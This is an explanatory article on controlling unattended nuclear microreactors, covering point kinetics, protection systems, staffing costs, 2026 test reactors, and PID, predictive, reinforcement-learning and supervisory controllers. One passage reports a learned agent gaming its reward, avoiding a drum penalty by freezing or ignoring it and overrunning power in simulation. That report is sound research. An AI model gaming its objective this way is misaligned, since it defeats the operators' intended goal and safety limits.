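# Autonomous control of unattended nuclear reactors: handling uncertainty, explaining actions and earning trust

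## Reactors without staff on site and what must be controlled

A microreactor is a very small nuclear reactor. Stevens, Oncken and colleagues (2024) put the usual upper limit at 20 megawatts of heat, compared with roughly 3,000 for a large power station. They list remote communities, mines and military bases as places that might use one. Developers want to build microreactors in factories, ship them, and in many cases run them with no operating staff on site. People may still monitor an unattended reactor from elsewhere. In remote operation, a crew in a distant centre reads the instruments and sends commands over a communication link. In autonomous operation, the control system (the equipment and software that hold power and temperature at the wanted values) chooses and carries out actions within set limits, without waiting for a person. Many proposals combine the two.

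Whether either arrangement can work depends first on how fast a reactor changes and how much the core corrects those changes by itself.

### The chain reaction and its timescales

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fragments heat the fuel and two or three new neutrons fly out, some of which split more nuclei. If each fission causes on average exactly one more, power holds steady and engineers call the reactor critical. A reactor can be critical at less than a watt or at full power. Reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, measures how far the reactor is from that balance, where k is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. Power tends to rise when ρ is positive and fall when it is negative.

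Many microreactor designs adjust reactivity with control drums, which are rotating cylinders beside the core with neutron absorber along one side. Turning the absorber towards the core lowers reactivity. Each degree of rotation changes reactivity most when the absorber is about halfway between facing the core and facing away from it, and almost not at all when it is at either of those positions. A controller therefore needs the drum's current angle to predict the effect of turning it further.

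Nearly all fission neutrons appear at once. A small fraction, about 0.65% for uranium-235, comes out seconds later, when certain fission products decay. These delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable, and the one-group point kinetics equations show why. They treat the core as a single point and lump all the delayed neutrons into one group with one average decay rate:

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \frac{\rho-\beta}{\Lambda}\,n + \lambda C, \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{\Lambda}\,n - \lambda C$$

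Here n is the number of neutrons, which is proportional to power, and C is the number of nuclei that have yet to release a delayed neutron. The generation time Λ is the average time from one generation of neutrons to the next, β is the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, and λ is the decay constant of the delayed group.

Take a reactor running steadily, and suppose that a drum turns and adds a reactivity of 0.001. Let Λ = 0.0001 s, β = 0.0065 and λ = 0.08 per second. Looking for solutions that grow as e^(ωt) gives a quadratic:

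$$\Lambda\omega^2 + (\beta-\rho+\lambda\Lambda)\,\omega - \lambda\rho = 0$$

Its roots are about −55 and +0.0145 per second. The negative root describes a quick adjustment in which power rises by about 18%, to β/(β − ρ) times its initial value, within a tenth of a second. The positive root describes the slower growth that follows, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 69 seconds. Including the initial rise, power doubles in about 36 seconds. Without delayed neutrons, the equations reduce to dn/dt = (ρ/Λ)n, and power grows by a factor of e every 0.1 seconds, or about 22,000 times in one second.

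The difference comes from averaging over all neutrons. Only 0.65% are delayed, but they arrive 12.5 seconds late on average, which raises the mean wait to about 0.08 seconds, some 800 times the generation time.

Sixty-nine seconds is a long time for a computer. Agarwal (2025), in *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, describes a project to test an autonomous controller on PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor, with data arriving once a second. In the worked case power climbs about 1.5% between two such readings, once the first step is over. The software has time to compare sensors, simulate a few possible moves and turn a drum. A person who is already watching has time to act as well, though not much time to puzzle over an unfamiliar alarm, and nobody has time to drive to the site. (The Purdue model uses six delayed groups instead of one and adds power feedback, which matters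 for accuracy and hardly at all for the order of magnitude.)

The margin disappears as ρ approaches β. At a reactivity of 0.0075, the chain reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons, and the e-fold time is back to about 0.1 s. Designers therefore limit how much reactivity the drums can add and how fast. A motor geared to add at most 0.0001 per second would need 65 seconds to reach β, even if the software drove it the wrong way the whole time.

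The core's temperature also affects reactivity. As the fuel warms, its uranium-238 captures more neutrons, and as the core expands, more neutrons leak out. In most designs both effects lower reactivity. If each degree of warming removes 0.00002, an illustrative figure, the added 0.001 is gone once the core is 50 degrees hotter, and power levels off without any drum movement. The same feedback lets a reactor follow its load. When the load draws more heat, the core cools, reactivity rises, and power climbs until supply matches demand. Feedback does not hold the temperature at a chosen value, so much of a controller's routine work is adjusting the drums to bring the temperature back to that value. Because a core gains reactivity as it cools, the shutdown equipment must be strong enough to keep a cold core shut down as well as a hot one.

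Xenon-135 changes a reactor's reactivity over hours. It absorbs neutrons more strongly than almost any other nucleus, and most of it comes from the decay of iodine-135, a fission product with a half-life of 6.6 hours. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. When power drops, they destroy less of it while the iodine keeps decaying, so xenon builds up for some hours and lowers reactivity. The xenon then decays and reactivity rises again. The controller has to offset the whole swing, which is usually much smaller in a microreactor than in a large plant because the neutron flux is lower.

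After the chain reaction stops, fission products keep releasing decay heat, which the control drums cannot turn off. This heat equals 6 or 7% of the previous power at the moment of shutdown, a little over 1% after an hour and about half a percent after a day. A large station produces some 200 megawatts of it at first and needs a working cooling system to remove it. A 1-megawatt core produces about 65 kilowatts at first and 5 kilowatts a day later, which a small vessel can lose through its walls to the surrounding air or ground. Engineers call this passive safety because it relies on physical effects and needs no power supply or human action. It is the strongest technical reason to think that very small reactors could do without staff.

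### The control system and the protection system

The protection system is separate, simpler equipment that shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, whatever the control system is doing. The measurements include reactor power, how quickly it is rising, and coolant temperature. Several channels usually vote, so that one broken sensor can neither block a shutdown nor cause one. A vote to shut down cuts the current to a magnet or clutch, and gravity or a spring then moves the absorber in. Loss of electrical power has the same effect.

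This division determines the consequences of a bad decision by the controller. If the software turns a drum the wrong way, the protection system should stop the chain reaction and passive heat loss should remove the decay heat, leaving the reactor safely shut down. A crew on site could then find the cause and restart it, but a mine or base with an unattended reactor loses its supply until somebody can establish what happened, perhaps after a flight. The controller's errors therefore mostly result in lost electricity, provided that the control and protection systems are independent. A fault in a shared sensor or network, or a jammed drum that serves both systems, can defeat both at once.

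### Small reactors that physics mostly ran

Reactors have run before with little or no human attention. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited designed SLOWPOKE-2, a 20-kilowatt research reactor that sits in a pool of water, and Canada's regulator allowed it to run overnight unattended, under remote monitoring. The regulator allowed this because of the reactor's physical properties. Natural circulation of the pool water cools the core, and reactivity falls as the water warms. The designers also kept the total spare reactivity to about 0.004, which is below the delayed neutron fraction, so power cannot grow on the 0.1-second scale even if the control rod is fully withdrawn.

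In April 1965 the United States launched SNAP-10A, a reactor that supplied about 500 watts of electricity in orbit. Ground staff started it by radio, and control drums brought it up to power. After the start-up period, temperature feedback held it steady without active control. It ran for 43 days, until an electrical fault elsewhere on the spacecraft shut it down, and nobody could go and replace the failed part. A twin on the ground ran for more than 10,000 hours.

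In March 2018, NASA and the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested a space reactor design in Nevada, in a test called KRUSTY. The reactor ran for 28 hours and produced a few kilowatts of heat. When engineers cut the heat removal to imitate failed engines, fission power fell to match without any movement of the control element. A crew supervised the test from a control room throughout.

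These reactors show that a small core can regulate its own power. But they produced only kilowatts, and none had to supply a paying customer whose demand changed hourly for years. A more powerful reactor produces more decay heat, and more is lost when it stops.

### Automatic, remote and autonomous

"Automation" and "autonomy" are easily confused in discussions of reactors that run without staff. *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, by Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, defines automation as a device or system that carries out a function, and autonomy as the ability to bring something about without direct human action. The researchers are from Idaho National Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. Autonomy comes in degrees, from a little in a power drill to a lot in an aircraft's autopilot.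 The paper counts physics-based components as automation, alongside artificial intelligence. By these definitions, SLOWPOKE-2 had considerable autonomy with very little software.

The same paper defines remote operation as "command and control of the reactor" from outside the site boundary. Watching data from outside is only remote monitoring. The distinction is not sharp, because a distant engineer who recommends an action, or a distant manager who orders one, is already part of the decision. Hughes Green and colleagues sketch two layouts for remote operation. One keeps a complete control room on site, with people available to take over. The other, the unattended reactor, has no control room on site, perhaps just a local panel for shutting down, and staff are sent out when the plant needs them.

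An autonomous system must meet a higher standard. Without outside intervention, it must do its task, perform well under significant uncertainty for extended periods with little or no communication, and compensate for failures. The NRC's *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025), a staff document that does not state official positions, apply the idea to whole plants, describing an autonomous plant as one that can operate and fulfil its safety functions without a human operator. If the communication link is cut, a remotely operated reactor must hold its state or shut down, while an autonomous one keeps operating and compensates if a pump fails during the outage.

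### What the staff do now

People on shift notice that something has changed, work out why, decide what to do and do it. They also repair what broke and answer to managers and regulators for the result.

Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors psychologists at the NRC, write in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* that operators have long relied on vibration and sound as well as dials. Someone walking past a pump may hear a worn bearing or smell hot insulation even where there is no sensor. A remote crew has only its displays, so at an unattended site every such cue is lost unless an instrument detects it.

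People can diagnose, decide and act as long as the link works and the reactor changes slowly. If the link can fail, software must be able to do all three, at least well enough to bring the reactor to a safe, stable state. The industry's expectations fall well short of full autonomy. In preliminary results from the survey that Agarwal presented, 79% of respondents expected limited or no human action during steady operation. Only 29% expected this during start-up and shutdown, and the same share expected it in abnormal conditions, where 34% expected extensive human action. The percentages are consistent with about 38 respondents.

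Software cannot do the repairs. Spare equipment can cover some failures, and a travelling crew has to deal with the rest, so the controller must work with a failed sensor or a stuck drum until the crew arrives. A program can record what it did and why, but the organisation that holds the licence remains accountable for it. Designers have to divide the remaining functions, and Morrow and Hughes Green describe the options as people, automation, passive features and the inherent characteristics of the design.

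### Why developers want empty sites

The main reason for automated or autonomous operation is to save money. Respondents to the survey in Agarwal's slides ranked four benefits, with 1 as the biggest. Lower operating and maintenance cost averaged 1.9, ahead of safety and plant efficiency at 2.56 each.

Small reactors are under pressure to cut staff because they produce little electricity over which to spread the cost of each post. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and an employee works perhaps 1,800 of them. At an assumed $200,000 per person, including overheads, the post costs $1 million a year. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time, that adds 13 cents to the cost of each of its 7.9 million megawatt-hours. A 1-megawatt reactor produces only 7,900 megawatt-hours, so the same post adds $127 to each, which is more than wholesale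 electricity costs in most places. A remote village that burns diesel might accept that for one post, but not for a full shift. According to the NRC tables, several potential applicants want a fire brigade smaller than the traditional five people. On these assumptions, a five-person brigade with no other duties would add over $600 per megawatt-hour.

The two ways to lower this cost are to cut the number of posts and to share them among reactors. If one operator in a central room looks after ten 1-megawatt reactors, the $127 falls to about $13, which is why proposals for remote centres nearly always involve a fleet.

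The saving is still a projection. An unattended site has added costs for more sensors, secure communications and a repair crew on call. The foreword to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) notes that no reliable operating data yet support the assumption that small reactors need fewer operators. Jeff Waksman, a US Army official who speaks for the Army's reactor programme, said in Federal News Network's *Army awards $2.2B in contracts for nuclear microreactors* (2026) that "nobody knows what these microreactors are going to cost."

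### Where microreactors stand in late 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy (DOE) to have at least three test reactors critical by 4 July 2026. Four reached criticality by that date under DOE authorisation. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new US microreactor designs that reached criticality during the year, including two experiments at a national facility in Nevada.

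| Reactor | Developer | Place | First criticality, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Nevada | April–May |
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Utah | 18 June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho | 30 June or 1 July |
| Critical Test Reactor | Aalo Atomics | Idaho | 4 July |
| Groves | Oklo | Texas | 5 August |
| eVinci, one-fifth scale | Westinghouse | Nevada | 24 August |

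The sources differ only on the date for Unity. Luongo's *The Microreactor Miracle Meets a Morphing AI-Nuclear Future* (2026) and Freedom Bunker give 30 June, while World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) gives 1 July.

These tests show less about unattended operation than the headlines suggest. Mark-0's zero-power test checked the physics models, core geometry and control elements without producing significant heat, as New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* explains. Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor* adds that Antares learned how its control drums behave, which is useful to anyone writing a controller. But a core that stays cold shows almost no temperature feedback, builds up negligible xenon and produces almost no decay heat. Westinghouse went a little further on 3 September, when it took its eVinci test reactor critical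 again at 663 °C. Comparing the hot and cold results should show how temperature changes reactivity. Antares has since dismantled Mark-0, and Freedom Bunker reports that the company wants its successor, Mark-1, to generate electricity at full output for half of 2027.

The largest customer so far is the US Army. On 26 August 2026 its Janus programme chose Antares, BWXT, General Atomics, Radiant and Westinghouse, each paired with one base, for awards of up to $2.2 billion in all. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026) describes more than 20 reactors, which the contractors will own and operate, and gives September 2028 as the target for the first. According to MeriTalk's *Army Selects 5 Vendors, 5 Sites for Janus Program*, Waksman told reporters that the five companies "definitely will not" all have a reactor running by then; only one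 is required. The Army measures success by years of operation at high output, so a controller that shut down safely whenever it was unsure would fail.

Three more reactors are close to starting. In November, Last Energy's pilot in Texas had only its readiness review left. Idaho National Laboratory's MARVEL was due to go critical in December, according to gHale's *Safety Checks Approved for MARVEL Reactor* (2026). Radiant's Kaleidos, also in Idaho, bears most directly on autonomy. In July, Radiant's *Five Phase Testing Program Targets More Than 150 Hours at Full Power* (2026) promised a full-power test that summer. The schedule slipped, and by early December DOE had cleared the company to prepare for start-up, with fuel loading next, according to the Russian-language report *В США готовят к запуску портативный ядерный реактор Kaleidos* (2026).

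The campaign begins at zero power, climbs in steps to 1 megawatt of heat, and is to finish with at least 150 hours at full power and temperature without operator intervention. That is a little over six days, long enough for xenon to settle and for temperature feedback to act on a core at operating temperature. Operators are still involved, and before giving clearance, DOE's reviewers interviewed them and used simulated scenarios to check that they were ready for emergencies. A successful run would show that the plant can hold steady power for about six days without intervention, but the published plan does not mention testing how it would behave with a failed sensor, a lost communications link and the nearest technician a day away.

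## How a controller chooses the next action

At steady power, a controller does little more than turn the drums slightly now and then to offset xenon. To follow a village's demand through the day, it must decide about every second which way to turn the drums and how fast. Researchers at the University of Michigan have tried very different methods for making this decision on one design, Holos-Quad. This helium-cooled reactor from HolosGen would produce 22 megawatts of heat, fit in a shipping container and adjust its power with eight drums.

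Every method has to allow for the drums' uneven effect on reactivity. Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the reactivity that a drum adds at angle θ as

$$\rho(\theta)=\frac{\rho_{\max}}{2}\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

where θ is 0° with the absorber facing the core and 180° with it facing away. The effect of one more degree is then proportional to sin θ, so a degree of rotation at 90° changes reactivity twice as much as a degree at 30°.

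### Correcting the error: PID control

Most industrial control loops use the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) law. Its input is the error e, the demanded power minus the measured power, and its output u is a command to the actuator:

$$u(t)=K_p\,e(t)+K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau+K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past error, so a small persistent offset eventually produces a large correction. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. Engineers tune the three gains, K, for the plant.

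In the Michigan benchmark, u is the speed of the drums in degrees per second, with a limit of 0.5. Tunkle and colleagues ran two search algorithms to find the gains that minimised total error on a 200-second practice run, with power measured in percent of full power. Both found K_p = 0.078, K_i = 0 and K_d = 0.3. If power is 1% too high and the gap is growing by 0.2% per second, the controller turns the drums inwards at 0.078 + 0.06 = 0.138 degrees per second.

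The integral gain is zero, probably because the command sets the drum's speed. An integral term normally removes a lasting error, but here the drum's angle is already the integral of its speed, so the drum keeps moving until the error is gone. If slow xenon changes force the drums to turn at a thousandth of a degree per second, the steady error is only 0.001/0.078, or about 0.013% of full power.

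This method is the easiest to interpret because anyone with the log and the gains can recompute a command on a pocket calculator and see how much each term contributed to it.

This simplicity also causes weaknesses. Fixed gains are right for one drum angle and too strong or too weak at others. The control law contains no forecast and no limits on temperature or power, so designers have to add limits separately. If the motor is already at its top speed, a non-zero integral term keeps growing and later causes an overshoot unless the software freezes it. Delay also makes control worse. *Microreactor Automated Control System* (Ramuhalli, McConnell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Idaho National Laboratory in which a PID loop turned four real drums while a computer simulated the core. The loop followed a demand that rose and fell every 30 seconds, with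 some lag, but struggled when the cycle was 10 seconds.

### Planning ahead: model predictive control

Model predictive control replaces the fixed law with a small planning problem, which the computer solves afresh at every step. Its inputs are the estimated condition of the reactor, the demand over the next stretch of time and a model of how the reactor responds. In a common form, the computer looks for the drum speeds u₀ to u_{N−1} over the next N steps that minimise

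$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(P_k-P_k^{*}\right)^2+r\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}u_k^2$$

subject to

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k,\qquad P_k\le P_{\max},\qquad T_k\le T_{\max},\qquad |u_k|\le u_{\max}$$

P is predicted power, P* is demand and T is fuel temperature. The state x contains every quantity the model carries from one step to the next, such as power, delayed neutrons, temperatures and drum angle. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the drums change it. The weight r sets how much tracking error the designer will accept to use the drum motors less. The controller sends only u₀ to the motors. One step later it takes new measurements, shifts the window forward and solves the problem again, which lets it correct for the model's errors.

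Suppose a mine is due to cut its power demand in 20 seconds, and the new power level needs the drums 15 degrees further in. At half a degree per second, that takes 30 seconds. A PID loop with no advance notice starts late and lags behind demand for much of that time, while a predictive controller with the schedule can start turning the drums beforehand. If demand drops without warning, the predictive controller loses this advantage, but the limits still apply.

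*Evaluation of Semi-Autonomous Passive Control Systems for HTGR Type Special Purpose Reactors* (Kochunas, 2023) describes how the Michigan version works. (HTGR stands for high-temperature gas-cooled reactor.) Every second, software called an observer updates the state from the latest measurements, inferring quantities that no sensor measures directly. The controller then linearises a point kinetics model of the reactor's physics around that state, replacing the model's curves with straight lines that are accurate nearby, and passes the result to OSQP, a standard optimisation program.

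The controller planned with a model much less detailed than the simulated plant, as it would on a real reactor. A code named PROTEUS calculated the neutron behaviour across a simplified version of the Holos-Quad core, and a second program calculated heat and coolant flow. Over one simulated hour, demand fell from 100% to 20% and returned to 100%, changing at 20% per minute. The root-mean-square error was 0.027% and the largest error was 0.234%. University of Michigan's *Nuclear microreactor controller offers autonomous load following* (2025) reports the same maximum error for the study as published in *Progress in Nuclear Energy*.

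Simulating that hour took 46 hours on 60 processor cores because the plant simulation was so detailed. In actual use, a real reactor would replace the simulation, and the controller would only have to solve one modest optimisation problem per second.

Kochunas varied the model's parameters and found that many could be off by around 30% without spoiling the result. The delayed neutron fraction and the effect of each degree of drum rotation mattered most. Linearising the model once and using the same straight-line approximation throughout gave large errors, because a drum's effect changes as it turns. Linearising again at every step, which engineers call adaptive model predictive control, solved this problem.

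A year later, in a talk of the same title, Kochunas (2024) put the method's value at "Not much for just reactivity control." A planner has little to plan when one actuator controls one quantity. The value would come from coordinating the whole plant, where drums, pumps and valves affect each other, and from including the condition of components in the plan. The team had also tried Gaussian process regression, a machine-learning technique, to learn how the linear model should change with operating conditions. Kochunas's slide on this concluded, "ML is dumb. Use your equations and math." The technique worked, but only after someone had solved the original problem to produce the training data.

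Other groups use the same scheme with different components. *GURU* (2026) describes a prototype that gets its reactivity curve from hundreds of neutron simulations at different drum angles. Its operator can request a power schedule, or as much power as a limit on fuel temperature allows. There is no natural way to express the second request in a PID controller. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Heat Pipe-Cooled Microreactors* (2024) describes a controller whose prediction model is learned from simulated data instead of derived from equations. It tests the controller in simulation, both in normal operation and after the failure of a heat pipe, one of the sealed tubes that carry heat out of the core.

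Computing becomes an obstacle when the model must stay nonlinear and cover the core in detail. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) models a large pressurised-water reactor, tracking iodine, xenon and power separately in each of several core zones. Simulating this model is the bottleneck, because the optimiser must run it many times for each decision. Tunkle and colleagues use this kind of computing load to argue that predictive control is impractical in real time for reactors with complex spatial behaviour. Their argument is fair for a full spatial model, but it does not apply to the Michigan controller, which kept the spatial detail in the simulated plant and out of the optimisation.

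The optimisation applies its limits to the model's predictions, and the reactor may behave differently, so a careful designer sets them tighter than the true limits to leave room for error. Sometimes no sequence of moves satisfies all the limits, and the solver returns no usable answer. The designer must decide in advance which limit can be relaxed in that case, or what the drums should do instead.

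The University of Michigan calls the controller "readily explainable" because it is based on physics and mathematics, which is partly right. The controller can display its forecast and show which limit stopped it from doing more, and an engineer can rerun a decision without that limit to see what changes. But each drum speed depends on the forecast, the weights and all the limits together, and nobody can check it by hand.

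### Learning by trial and error: reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does most of its computing before the reactor starts. A program, called the agent, controls a simulated reactor for a very long time and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a function (here a small neural network) that turns the current state into an action.

Tunkle and colleagues built their simulator from six groups of delayed neutrons, three temperatures and xenon. Each second the agent receives the measured power, the power one second earlier, the power wanted one second ahead, and the drum angle. Its action is a drum speed of up to 0.5 degrees per second in either direction. The reward for each second is

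$$r_t = 2-\left|\,p_{t+1}-p^{*}_{t+1}\right|$$

with both powers in percent of full power. The constant 2 pays the agent for keeping the run going, and the other term charges it for missing the demand. A training run stops early if the error passes 5%, if the drums reach either end of their travel or if power exceeds 110%, so an agent first has to learn to follow the demand roughly before it can collect much.

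Training uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. The agent starts with random network weights and picks its actions partly at random. A second output of the network, the critic, predicts how much reward should follow from each state. After each batch of experience from ten simulators running in parallel, the algorithm makes actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each change so that one misleading batch cannot ruin a good policy. Once training is over, the agent no longer picks actions at random.

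Every training run used the same 200-second profile, in which demand fell from 100% to 55% and then rose to 80%. The researchers allowed 2 million steps, and the best agent appeared after 1.2 million, or about two weeks of reactor time. They then tested this agent against the PID loop on three profiles new to both: steeper ramps, a descent to 30% power, and a 20,000-second run (about five and a half hours) in which xenon matters. The table gives the average error as a percentage of full power and includes three versions that move the drums separately.

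| Controller | Steeper ramps | Down to 30% | Long run | Drum movement, steeper ramps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.0064 | 92° |
| One agent, same speed for all drums | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 92° |
| One agent, eight separate speeds | 0.13 | 0.21 | 2.22 | 228° |
| The same, with a penalty for uneven movement | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.68 (ended early) | 101° |
| Eight agents sharing one policy | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 95° |

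On the short runs, the agent that turned all the drums together had less than half the average error of PID, with about the same drum movement. Tunkle and colleagues suggest that the agent does better at low power because it receives the drum angle, which PID does not, and so can learn to turn the drums further where each degree has less effect. If so, part of the advantage comes from the extra information rather than from the learning. The study did not include a PID loop whose gains vary with drum angle, which would use the same information.

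On the long run the order reversed, and PID's average error was about 40 times smaller than the agent's. The agent's error stayed within 1%, which the researchers consider acceptable, and PID still had the largest momentary error. But the agent let a small offset persist for long stretches while xenon changed. It has no memory beyond one second, and its 200 seconds of training did not penalise slow drift. The paper presents the result as successful generalisation from short training to long operation, which is true in the sense that the agent did not lose control. But the long run is the most relevant of the three for a reactor that has to run for months.

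The researchers added random error to the power measurement, with a standard deviation of up to 5% of full power, and ran each noise level 50 times. As the noise grew, the agents tracked better than PID and moved the drums less. This is unsurprising given the PID gains. With a standard deviation of 2% and one reading per second, noise alone produces raw PID commands with a standard deviation of about 1 degree per second, twice the speed limit, mostly through the derivative term. A working plant would filter the signal first, as Tunkle and colleagues point out, so a fair comparison would use a filtered PID loop.

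### Eight drums and one policy

A controller that moves each drum separately could even out a lopsided core or work around a stuck drum, but it could also make the core lopsided. The single agent with eight separate speeds had the lowest error on both short runs. It achieved this by turning some drums in while turning others out, and it used about two and a half times as much movement. In a real core this would push power towards one side. The simulator treats the core as a point, so the opposing movements cancelled out and the reward did not penalise them. On the long run many drums ended up at the limits of their travel, and the average error rose above 2%.

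Adding a penalty for uneven movement did not fix this. The agent learned to avoid the penalty by keeping all the drums still when it was weighted too heavily, and ignored it when it was weighted too lightly. The version in the table did well on short runs but failed early in the long one. Its total and average errors imply that it lasted about 1,550 of the 20,000 seconds. The only stated reason for ending a test run was power above 110%, so the agent appears to have driven the simulated reactor past that level, where a protection system would be expected to shut the plant down.

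The multi-agent version instead builds the core's symmetry into its structure. Each of its eight agents controls one drum and receives that drum's angle and the shared power readings, and all eight use the same policy. Drums at the same angle therefore get the same command and move in step without any penalty. When the researchers disabled one drum during the long run, the other seven moved further to compensate and stayed together.

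The arrangement also learns faster, because each simulated second supplies experience from all eight drums. The best shared policy appeared after about 1.5 million simulated seconds, compared with 2.8 million for the agent with eight free speeds and 3.5 million for the one with the penalty. University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* reports that training was at least twice as fast. The shared policy loses some precision because, during training, each agent sees the other seven drums moving partly at random and learns to allow for that. On the steeper ramps, it did slightly worse than PID.

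With one drum stuck, moving the other seven equally is probably wrong in a real core, since the drums nearest the stuck one should compensate more. Kochunas's team used 70 detailed physics simulations of the core to fit a formula that gives reactivity for any combination of drum angles in milliseconds, to within 0.0005 of the detailed result. A search algorithm then found eight angles that gave the wanted reactivity and kept power balanced between the quarters of the core, even with a drum stuck. Reinforcement learning can also account for the shape of the power distribution if the simulator represents it. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does so for twelve drums in a 4-megawatt design modelled on Westinghouse's eVinci.

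The policy is hard to interpret. It is a fixed function, so the same inputs always produce the same drum speed, and an engineer can plot that speed against error and angle. But no part of the network corresponds to "remove the remaining error", and Tunkle and colleagues treat the drift on the long run as an explainability problem. The network also contains no temperature limit. Limits come from the reward, a cap on the output or a separate checker, and variants called safe reinforcement learning build them into the training. The agent's timing is also fragile because it depends on readings exactly one second apart, while Ramuhalli and colleagues' hardware ran on cycles of 0.3 and 0.5 seconds and had noticeable communication delays.

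### Choosing modes and setpoints

All these controllers need a target, which a supervisory layer supplies. This layer decides whether the plant should be starting up, following demand or shutting down, and gives the control loops below it their setpoints, the values they should hold.

Such a layer also has to settle conflicts between loops. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) simulates a salt-cooled reactor with three PID loops, one for power and one each for the temperatures of the coolant entering and leaving the core. When power is reduced by 5% per minute, the loops slow the pumps to hold the core's temperatures steady, but temperatures in the secondary circuit drift. There are more quantities to control than actuators, so no tuning of the three loops can hold them all steady. The supervisory layer has to decide how far each quantity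 may drift and adjust the loops' targets accordingly.

Large plants have had a modest version for decades. In reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, an integrated control system takes a demand in megawatts and converts it into matching orders for the turbine, the feedwater pumps and the control rods. Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019), in *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*, went further in a design for a 3D-printed reactor that Oak Ridge planned but never built. They borrowed a three-layer structure from robotics:

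- The functional layer contains ordinary feedback loops that connect sensors to actuators and keep almost no stored information.
- The coordination layer keeps a record of what has already happened and runs routine sequences such as start-up.
- The organisation layer searches among possible futures, which can take a long time.

They are separated because stored information goes out of date. A planner that takes a minute to run bases its answer on minute-old data, which is acceptable for scheduling tomorrow's maintenance but dangerous for a drum command. The bottom layer therefore makes the quick decisions, using fresh readings.

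For the coordination layer, Cetiner and Ramuhalli chose a finite state machine, also called a finite state automaton. The designer lists every mode the plant can be in and every relevant event, then makes a table of which events move the plant from one mode to another. When an event occurs, the controller looks it up in the table to find the new mode and its setpoints. In a microreactor, for example, the event "core at operating temperature and all coolant pumps running" might move the plant from heat-up to power operation, while "pump stopped" in either mode moves it to controlled shutdown. If the table has no entry for an event in the current mode, the mode doesn't change.

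One reason for the choice is that operating procedures already have this form. Start-up and shutdown follow written steps with conditions for moving on, and they take a lot of labour. Another reason is that the finite list of modes makes the controller testable. A program can follow every possible path and confirm that none leads, for example, to withdrawing the absorber with the pumps off. Cetiner and Ramuhalli judged search-based planning too immature for their schedule and left the method for the top layer undecided.

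Each decision is very easy to follow because it comes from one mode, one event and one rule. Covering every case is harder. Ten components with three conditions each already make 59,049 combinations, so designers group them, which can hide a case that matters. The machine also relies on something else to turn continuous readings into events. A temperature hovering around a threshold can make the plant switch repeatedly between modes unless the designer sets separate thresholds for entering and leaving each mode.

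Work on this approach continues. *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* (Apte, 2026) profiles Lauren Fortier, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who once supervised reactor operations on a US aircraft carrier. For a master's degree, Fortier used a plant simulator to develop a supervisory control system, and wanted one central supervisor instead of many interlinked parts. MIT indexes the project under finite state automata and under Cetiner's name. According to Apte, the hard part is adapting operations designed for people so that machines can share in them. It is still only an assumption that lessons from the simulator will carry over to a real plant.

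Ramuhalli and colleagues' more recent system at Oak Ridge keeps the layering and adds three rules for the automated layer: it performs no safety function, does not interfere with any system that does, and never overrides an operator's command. These rules are meant to let the software count as non-safety equipment, which requires less proof.

A supervisor can also weigh current power output against wear on equipment. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) simulates a 280-megawatt salt-cooled reactor, far larger than a microreactor, whose two coolant pumps degrade with use. A reinforcement learning agent uses the requested power and the estimated health of the pumps to propose a power target and maintenance decisions. The proposed target then goes to a reference governor, an algorithm that predicts how a new setpoint would affect pump flow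 and temperatures. A typical governor moves the setpoint as far towards the proposed target as the limits allow. Three PID loops then adjust the control rod and the pumps to follow the resulting setpoint.

This division puts the learned agent where it can do the least immediate harm, because it never moves a rod and all its proposals have to pass the governor. The weak point is the governor's model, which has to stay accurate as the plant ages. One of the study's three demonstrations covers a full year of operation and maintenance planning, but it ran on a detailed simulation because no such reactor exists. The output is also less transparent than it looks. If the target is 80% when the customer asked for 90%, an operator can tell from the governor's record whether a limit intervened. If none did, the reason is a trade-off between revenue and pump life made inside a neural network, where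 it is hard to inspect.

### A language model that writes rod commands

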